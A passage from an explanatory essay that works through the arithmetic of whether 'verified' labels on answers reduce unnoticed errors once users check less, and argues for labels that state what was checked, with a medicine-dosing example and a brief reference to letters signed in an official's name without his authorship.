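Companies that pass an audit or add their own checking step may want to tell users that the answers are verified. Users could reasonably respond by checking less. Whether the label leaves users better off depends on how much the answers improve and how much the label changes users' behaviour.

Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *c* the share that users check, and assume that they catch every error in the answers they check. The share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is *e*(1 − *c*). With subscripts 1 and 2 for before and after the label, the label reduces undetected errors only if

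*e*₂(1 − *c*₂) < *e*₁(1 − *c*₁)

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and users check 30% of all answers, so 7% are wrong and unnoticed. A new checking step then reduces the wrong answers to 8%, but users who see that answers are labelled as verified check only 10% of them. Now 7.2% are wrong and unnoticed, slightly more than before, even though fewer answers are wrong. The new step reduces unnoticed errors only if users keep checking more than 12.5% of answers. Checking less saves them time, which may be worth the added risk for a recipe but not for a child's medicine.

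The word "verified" also doesn't specify what someone checked. It could mean that the links open, that a second model agreed, or that a doctor read the answer. In the NEH case, DOGE staff typed McDonald's name under letters he had not written, about decisions he had partly opposed. To each recipient, the letter appeared to have the approval of the official legally in charge.

A more useful label would list what was checked and what the checks did not cover. For the syrup, it might read, "Arithmetic checked. Strength of the syrup not given." This is hardly longer than a tick with the word "verified", and it prompts the parent to check the strength on the bottle.
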